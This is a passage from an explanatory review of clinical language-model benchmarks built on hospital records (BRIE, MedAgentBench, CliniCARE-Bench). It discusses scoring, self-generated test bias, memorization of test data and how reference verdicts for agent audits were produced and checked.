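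Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models. In the simplest setup, the model receives as many of the most recent notes as it can read at once. These are results for six of the nine:

| Model | Fact recall | Fact precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3.5 (27B) | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.43 | 0.48 |

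The highest recall of any model is 0.78 in the paper's main text and 0.79 in its detailed results, so every model left out more than a fifth of the reference facts. Newer models would probably do better.

Models rarely invented facts. On a sample of 50 questions, the patient's notes supported 99.2% of the facts in the replies. But this check, also made by a language model, is easy to pass because a fact needs support in only one note. If a 2018 note lists a drug that doctors stopped in 2020, a reply that presents the drug as current could still pass. Cahoon and colleagues compared their recall and precision grader with people, but reported no such comparison for this check.

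Omissions can mislead a doctor even when every stated fact is true. For a patient with stomach pain and a history of pancreatitis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the alcohol-linked attacks of December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two later admissions at which lipase, a pancreatic enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who read only the reply might assume that pancreatitis was causing the pain again.

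Recall was lower when the answer combined facts from several visits, by 0.12 on average in the simplest setup. It was also lower on the 63 questions whose oldest necessary fact lies more than 180,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) back in the record. The difference was 0.16 in the simplest setup and 0.25 when models received only the latest 180,000 tokens.

Searching the notes first avoided most of the second problem. In one setup, a program picked the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question and gave the model only those. Recall was about as high as with the full window or higher, and it did not drop significantly for old facts. The models also read 69% less text. Letting a model search the notes itself, step by step, did worse. Claude Opus 4.7's recall fell to 0.71, though its search tool could only match keywords.

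### The generator as a tested model

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote BRIE's questions and reference answers and was also one of the nine models tested. EHRBench avoided this overlap by not testing the model that wrote its questions.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and grade all three models on it. Each model ranked itself first. The advantage was smaller when an independent program graded the answers, which suggests that writing the test and grading it both contribute. The effect was strongest for languages the models write poorly, so it may be weaker for English hospital notes.

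*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the advantage seven models had on mathematics and language understanding tests they had written themselves. The advantage averaged about 10% of a typical model's score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Most of it (67% and 80%, respectively) came from wrong reference answers that the model repeated when it took the test. The physicians' review of BRIE's answers should therefore have removed much of the advantage, though less reliably for the 200 disputed answers.

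BRIE's precision results are consistent with the benchmark modestly favoring Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model ranked first of nine on precision, 6 points ahead of GPT-5.4, but fifth on recall. What it tends to include in an answer shaped the reference answers, and the grader comes from the same family of models. But its higher precision may instead come from writing shorter answers. Generating a second set of questions with another company's model would help separate the two explanations.

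*RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicts between social roles, included such a check. GPT-4.1 wrote the original scenarios, and a second model wrote a new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on both sets, so GPT-4.1 had no visible advantage on the scenarios it had written.

### Several reference answers for one question

A question such as "What treatment has she had for atrial fibrillation?" could refer to the patient's full treatment history, her latest procedure or her current drugs. If a benchmark has only one reference answer, a model loses marks for answering another reasonable reading of the question. Having clinicians write more answers would be expensive, but a generator can draft them cheaply.

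Cahoon and colleagues had a language model propose other readings for each of 100 BRIE questions, with different time frames, topics and levels of detail. The model also answered each reading from the patient's fact list. Four board-certified physicians checked the results and accepted at least one additional reading for 87 of the 100 questions, and about three per question on average. The step that made the questions sound natural had removed dates and other details, which probably made them more ambiguous.

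Cahoon and colleagues then scored each reply against every accepted answer and kept the highest score. Average recall rose by 0.12 and average precision by 0.14. The best and worst systems stayed the same, but Kimi K2.6, given the latest 180,000 tokens, moved from 10th to 4th place on recall.

Part of this gain comes from keeping the highest score, which can only stay the same or rise as a benchmark adds answers. Take an invented reply to the question above: "She had an ablation in 2022, stopped amiodarone in 2023 and takes apixaban." (An ablation destroys the heart tissue that causes the irregular rhythm, and amiodarone is a drug that steadies it.)

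| Reading of the question | Reference facts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Electric shock treatment in 2019, amiodarone from 2020, ablation in 2022, amiodarone stopped in 2023, apixaban now, metoprolol now | 50% | 100% |
| Latest procedure | Ablation in 2022 | 100% | 33% |
| Current drugs | Apixaban, metoprolol | 50% | 33% |
| Highest score in each column | | 100% | 100% |

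The reply leaves out half of the history and one of two current drugs, but gets full marks on both recall and precision. A reply can easily get high recall against a short reference answer and high precision against a long one. Cahoon and colleagues call this the most optimistic way of scoring. The true effect of allowing for other readings is probably smaller than 0.12. Taking recall and precision from the same reference answer would be fairer.

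### New questions from later admissions

Cahoon and colleagues also ran the generator on 100 patients admitted in 2026, about two years after the latest admissions in BRIE. This gave 1,000 new questions, which no clinician checked. They tested one model, Qwen 3.5 (27B), on three versions and averaged its results over four setups:

| Version | Questions | Fact recall | Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
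| BRIE after filtering | 508 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| BRIE before filtering | 675 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 2026 admissions, unchecked | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The new version is about as difficult as the old one, and the same kinds of question remain hard. Cahoon and colleagues conclude that the generator can keep producing tests without clinicians. Their statistical test only partly supports this conclusion. It shows that the new questions are not easier by 5 points or more, but it does not show that they are no harder. In the simplest setup, recall on questions about very old facts was 9.5 points lower in the new version.

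Equal difficulty is also weak evidence of equal quality. In BRIE, filtering removed 167 questions, 110 of them because they were not clinically relevant, and average recall did not change, so the rejected questions must have been about as hard as the rest. Qwen's average might therefore look much the same even if half of the new questions were irrelevant.

If the generator worked as well on the 2026 admissions as it had before, about 250 of the 1,000 new questions would have failed BRIE's filter. It may have done worse. The physicians reviewed the output of one model, with one set of instructions, on notes from one hospital, and changing any of these could change the error rate. For example, a hospital may adopt new note templates, or an AI company may withdraw the model that runs the generator. Cahoon and colleagues say that the generator still needs testing at other institutions.

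One review of the generator therefore does not establish the quality of everything it produces later, but a small check of each new version would help. If physicians judged 100 randomly chosen new questions and found 84% relevant, the true share would probably be within about 7 points of that. This check would be enough to detect a sharp fall in quality and would take less than a sixth of the original reviewing work.

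Having clinicians review every question is more expensive than validating the generator. LiveClin's current version was checked by 239 physicians, which took 1,772 hours and cost $42,304, or about $23 for each of the 1,822 question sets that passed. Wang and colleagues plan to update the benchmark twice a year.

### Test data in training sets

Language models are trained on large collections of text, which may include published test questions and their answers. A model can then score well by reproducing memorized answers. Benchmark builders can limit this by testing on material newer than the model's training data.

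*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from online medical communities. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on cases dated after their training data ended. In a pilot study for LiveClin, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older case reports and almost 10 points lower on reports published after its training data ended.

These drops are consistent with memorization but do not prove it. Medical knowledge changes, and a model's training data cannot include guidelines that appeared after its training. The newer cases may also be harder.

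BRIE could enter training data by different routes because its notes are not on the open web. Stanford uses the same collection of records to develop AI models, so Cahoon and colleagues drew BRIE's patients from a part set aside for testing. They plan to release BRIE only to approved users, but a user could still train a model on it, by accident or on purpose. A new version then replaces the questions, answers and patients' notes. For example, a model whose training ended before 2026 cannot have seen notes that staff wrote in 2026.

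Regenerating the benchmark can also help detect memorization. Qwen is unlikely to have seen the old version, yet its recall fell by 3 points on the new one, so a drop of that size is probably ordinary variation between patients. If a later model lost 15 points while others lost 3, it probably trained on the old questions.

New versions make scores harder to compare over time. Qwen's recall was 0.73 on the original BRIE but 0.70 on the 2026 questions, so a newer model with a recall of 0.72 on the 2026 questions would look worse than Qwen if compared with the original score, even though it did better on the same questions. Researchers therefore have to rerun older models on each new version, and some may no longer be available.

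## Whole records as a test environment: CliniCARE-Bench

Most of the benchmarks described so far give the model an extract of the record that a program or a person prepared. A builder can avoid some of the choices involved in preparing an extract by giving an AI agent access to the whole record and having it find the evidence itself. The builder still has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and now also what counts as an adequate search.

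### MedAgentBench: tasks in a simulated record system

Researchers at Stanford University published MedAgentBench in 2025. It simulates a hospital's record system, with 100 patients and more than 700,000 data elements. Physicians wrote its 300 tasks, which fall into ten types. Some tasks require only one value from the record, while others take several steps and end with the agent placing an order. The agent interacts with the system through FHIR, a standard interface for exchanging health records between software systems.

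In one task, the agent must find a patient's latest potassium level. If it is low, the agent must order replacement potassium and a repeat test for 8 am the next day. The dose is 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 below 3.5, so a patient at 3.2 needs 30. A grading program looks up the same data and checks the agent's answer and orders. An agent that orders the repeat test for a patient with normal potassium fails the task.

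The best of the 12 models in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.7% of the tasks. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues reached 91% with GPT-4.1 in *MedAgentBench v2* by rewriting the instructions and adding a calculator and ready-made search tools. Success rose to 98% when they also let the agent store short lessons from some of its failures, based on the expected answers.

Part of that last gain came from learning the benchmark's conventions. In one task, the agent must order a new HbA1c test (a measure of long-term blood sugar) if the last result is more than a year old, but the instructions don't cover patients who have never had the test. The grader requires an order for these patients too, and the agent learned this from a stored lesson.

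The graders can also mark sound work as wrong. In one of the new tasks that Chen and colleagues added, the agent replied "-1" for missing data where the grader required "-1" twice. Their agent also received at most 200 results per search, while the grader could use up to 5,000.

The 300 new tasks have another weakness. The language model o3 drafted them from two patients' records, a physician chose the ten best, and the researchers made 30 versions of each by inserting random patients. In one task, the agent must confirm that the patient has cancer of the left kidney and, if the last scan is more than three months old, order a new one. Few random patients have this cancer, so the correct action is probably to do nothing in most versions of this task. The agent completed 88.7% of the new tasks.

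Later benchmarks of this kind use larger or more realistic sets of tasks. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions from clinicians about MIMIC-IV records, including some for which a search finds nothing relevant. The tasks in *PhysicianBench* (2026) come from real consultations and involve searching, reasoning, ordering and documentation. A separate panel of physicians validated them, and the grader checks the state of the record after the agent finishes.

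### Audits with four possible verdicts

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests agents on auditing care that has already happened. It has 25 scenarios with 30 MIMIC-IV patients each, or 750 cases. The agents check whether staff followed a protocol in some scenarios and whether a complication occurred in others. Because the audits are retrospective, the hindsight in a discharge summary is legitimate evidence, though it would be leakage in a diagnosis test.

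The agent must return one of four verdicts:

- **Yes** or **No**, if the record settles the question.
- **Lack of data**, if evidence that the question requires is missing or unreliable.
- **Medically ambiguous**, if the evidence is there but supports more than one reasonable interpretation.

EHRSQL also has unanswerable questions, but they are about data the database never holds. In CliniCARE-Bench, the same question can have a firm answer for one patient and none for another. One scenario compares a patient's drugs at home, in the hospital and at discharge. If the patient did not come through the emergency department, no list of home drugs exists, and the verdict is lack of data. If a drug disappears from the discharge list and it is unclear whether the doctor meant to stop it, the verdict is medically ambiguous.

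The agent searches one patient's record at a time, with separate tools for notes, laboratory results, drugs, scans and other categories. It can also run limited SQL queries and do calculations. The records cover 41 tables that nobody has joined or summarized in advance, so the agent must reconcile notes and tables that disagree. The system logs every step.

The agent also has a library of clinical guidelines and must work out which apply. One that applies to the sepsis care audit is SEP-1, a US quality measure. According to Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023), it requires staff, within three hours, to measure lactate, draw blood cultures, give broad-spectrum antibiotics and, for some patients, infuse fluids. Missing any one of these steps counts as failing the whole measure. The 16 systems tested averaged 76.0% on this audit.

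### One audit from question to verdict

Another scenario asks whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The sign of injury is a rise in creatinine above the patient's baseline, by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to at least 1.5 times the baseline. The baseline is the lowest value from 3 to 12 months before admission or, if there is none, the value at admission. Take an invented patient:

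| Time | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Previous October, earlier stay | Lowest creatinine 0.9 |
| May 3, 09:00 | Admission, creatinine 1.1 |
| May 4, 14:00 | Doctor orders a CT scan |
| May 4, 22:00 | Scan takes place, according to the radiology report |
| May 5, 06:00 | Creatinine 1.0 |
| May 6, 06:00 | Creatinine 1.1 |
| May 6, 18:00 | Creatinine 1.3 |

The baseline is 0.9, so any value of 1.2 or more counts as an injury. The 48-hour window after the scan ends at 22:00 on May 6, and the last value, 1.3, falls within it. The patient has no chronic kidney failure, so the verdict is Yes.

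Three plausible mistakes would each lead an agent to answer No. An agent that used the admission value as the baseline would look for a creatinine of 1.4. One that checked only the first result after the scan would stop at 1.0. One that counted time from the order instead of the scan would stop at 14:00 on May 6 and miss the 1.3.

Small changes to the record lead to the other verdicts:

| Change | Verdict |
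|---|---|
| The last creatinine is 1.1 | No |
| Staff tested creatinine only once after the scan, and it was 1.0 | Lack of data |
| The patient was already on long-term dialysis | Medically ambiguous |

The written criteria fit some patients poorly. Any order for hemodialysis counts as a sign of chronic kidney failure, so a patient who needed emergency dialysis because of an injury after the scan could count as ambiguous. If our patient's creatinine had been 1.6 on arrival and stayed at that level, the verdict would be Yes, even though nothing changed after the scan. A patient with stage 4 chronic kidney disease, a stable baseline and no rise fits none of the four verdicts. Two clinicians reviewed every scenario, but gaps like these are hard to notice without working through examples.

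### How the reference verdicts were produced

Reading 750 full records by hand would have been expensive, so Chatrath and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each investigate every case. These models received the full written criteria, which the tested agents do not see. The majority verdict became the reference, and clinicians decided the 11 cases in which all three verdicts differed.

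Clinicians then checked a sample of 75 cases, three per scenario, with one reviewer each:

| Verdicts of the three systems | Cases in the benchmark | Cases checked | Clinician agreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 556 | 46 | 46 |
| Two against one | 183 | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| All different | 11 | 5 | No majority verdict to check |

If a quarter of the 183 split cases have a wrong reference verdict, about 46 cases, or 6% of the benchmark, are affected. The estimate is rough because it depends on 24 cases. In all six disagreements, the clinician agreed with the outvoted system.

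The check was also less independent than it sounds. The clinicians saw the three systems' reports, without the models' names, but did not search the record themselves, so they could not have noticed a laboratory result that all three systems had missed. Chatrath and colleagues say so in the paper and explain that they wanted to save the clinicians' time for medical judgment. But Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) call the clinicians' judgment "independent" in the company's announcement, which has the same main title as the paper.

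Two clinicians reviewed the same reports for 25 cases. They agreed with each other on 80% of the verdicts (kappa 0.69), and each agreed more closely with the reference (kappa 0.87 and 0.81). The paper presents this as support for the reference verdicts, but some of that agreement was to be expected because both clinicians had read the reports from which the reference came. By contrast, the physicians who rechecked MedCalc-Bench mostly worked out their own answers without seeing either label.

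### Scoring the investigation

An agent can reach the right verdict by guessing or by a shortcut, so CliniCARE-Bench also scores the steps it took. For each scenario, clinicians wrote four to nine required steps and three to eight forbidden ones, each worth one or two points. Forbidden steps include treating the time of an order as the time of the procedure and inferring an outcome from a billing code alone. GPT-5.5 checks the agent's report and log for these steps.

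process score = (points for required steps taken − points for forbidden steps taken) / points for all required steps

The score cannot fall below zero. An agent that earns 8 of 10 possible points but takes a forbidden step that deducts 2 gets 60%. A second measure, defect-free accuracy, counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no forbidden step.

One case shows how far the verdict and the process can diverge. A patient with liver cirrhosis came to the hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, confusion caused by liver failure. The audit is meant to determine whether the record shows what triggered the episode and whether the staff checked the likely causes. The patient had stopped taking the drug that clears the toxins that cause this confusion, a common trigger. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had sampled for infection, so the reference verdict is "lack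 of data".

Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a firm verdict, and 12 of these said Yes. Seven of them took the forbidden step of ruling out an infection of the fluid without testing the fluid, relying on blood and urine cultures and a chest X-ray. GPT-5.6 Sol pointed out the missing test but still answered No.

The three systems that gave the correct verdict met none of the nine process criteria. One of them stated a confidence of 0%, so its search may have failed. An agent that finds nothing tends to report a lack of data, which was the correct answer in this case.

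The reference verdict is also debatable, since many doctors would say the missed drug was enough to explain the episode. The verdict follows from the scenario's requirement that staff had checked the other causes too.

### Results for 16 systems

Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%, and defect-free accuracy was 4.8 to 14.8 points lower. The table shows seven of the systems. The last two columns give the share of mistakes in each direction: firm verdicts on cases the record cannot settle, and indeterminate verdicts on cases it can.

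| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Wrongly firm | Wrongly indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 31.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% | 14.0% |

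Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to the leaders on accuracy but falls well behind once forbidden steps are penalized, because about one in five of its correct verdicts involved such a step. Judging the process is also uncertain, since five AI judges grading the same logs disagreed on 16% of the criteria. GPT-5.5 helped set the reference verdicts, judged the process and was the top-ranked system. Its vote made no difference in the 556 unanimous cases, but it could decide the reference verdict in a split case.

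The published figures imply that nine of the 16 systems abstained too rarely, although Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all of them did. They reason that each system was wrongly firm at a higher rate than it was wrongly indeterminate, but the first rate is a share of an implied 150 cases that the record cannot settle, and the second is a share of the 600 that it can. Claude Opus 5 was wrongly firm in 48 cases and wrongly indeterminate in 63, so it gave 165 indeterminate verdicts in all, more than the reference's 150. Seven systems abstained more often than the reference did, and their main problem was abstaining on the wrong cases.

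Some of these mistakes probably happen because the agents are not shown the criteria. An agent that finds one normal creatinine after a scan may reasonably answer No if it has not been told that a No requires two. The three systems that set the reference verdicts had the full criteria, and on average each agreed with the final reference on about 90% of cases. Without the criteria, GPT-5.5 scored 76.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 72.7%. The comparison favors the three systems because the 90% figure includes each system's own vote, but the gap is large.

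Pneumonia is the clearest candidate for such a mismatch. In that scenario, which uses the CURB-65 score, the systems averaged 37.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a strong system, got only 10%, while random guessing among four verdicts would score 25%. A result this far below chance suggests that it consistently applied a different rule, not that it failed to read the chart. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the weakest systems overall, did best, with 63%. Each scenario has 30 patients, so one case is worth 3.3 points, and most smaller differences between systems on a single audit mean little.

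Repeating an audit does not reliably expose an error. Five systems each tried 148 of the cases three times and gave the same wrong verdict every time on 13.5% to 20.9% of them, depending on the system. Removing the guideline library changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +2.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

### What searching the whole record repairs

The main improvement is that nobody selects the evidence in advance. An agent in CliniCARE-Bench could retrieve both bilirubin results of the invented woman with cholecystitis, whereas MIMIC-CDM keeps only the first. A missing test is also part of the question and may determine the verdict, while in MIMIC-CDM it is only an obstacle.

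Chatrath and colleagues chose the patients and deliberately included many cases with missing or conflicting evidence, so the mix of cases does not show how often real audits would end without a verdict. They also specified which three to nine tables an adequate search covers in each scenario. The systems queried 69% to 90% of these tables on average, and their reports covered 60% to 84% of the required findings.

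### What it leaves in place

Even an agent that searches the records perfectly will find any errors the hospital recorded, and the clinicians and the three systems behind the reference verdict would probably accept those errors too. The criteria for the kidney audit also count billing codes as evidence of chronic kidney failure, so billing errors can change a verdict.

"Lack of data" can also mean that the data are in the hospital's chart but missing from MIMIC-IV. One scenario concerns whether care in the last 72 hours of life matched the patient's documented wishes. Staff may have recorded those wishes in progress notes, which the public release does not include. A system that did well on CliniCARE-Bench would still need testing on complete charts and at hospitals other than the one in Boston.

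The tools in the test also work more reliably than a hospital's software might. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the tools of existing clinical agent tasks. Nine model configurations failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the tests with faults, on tasks they had solved without faults. Adding software that checks what the agent reads and whether its changes to the record went through raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 points.
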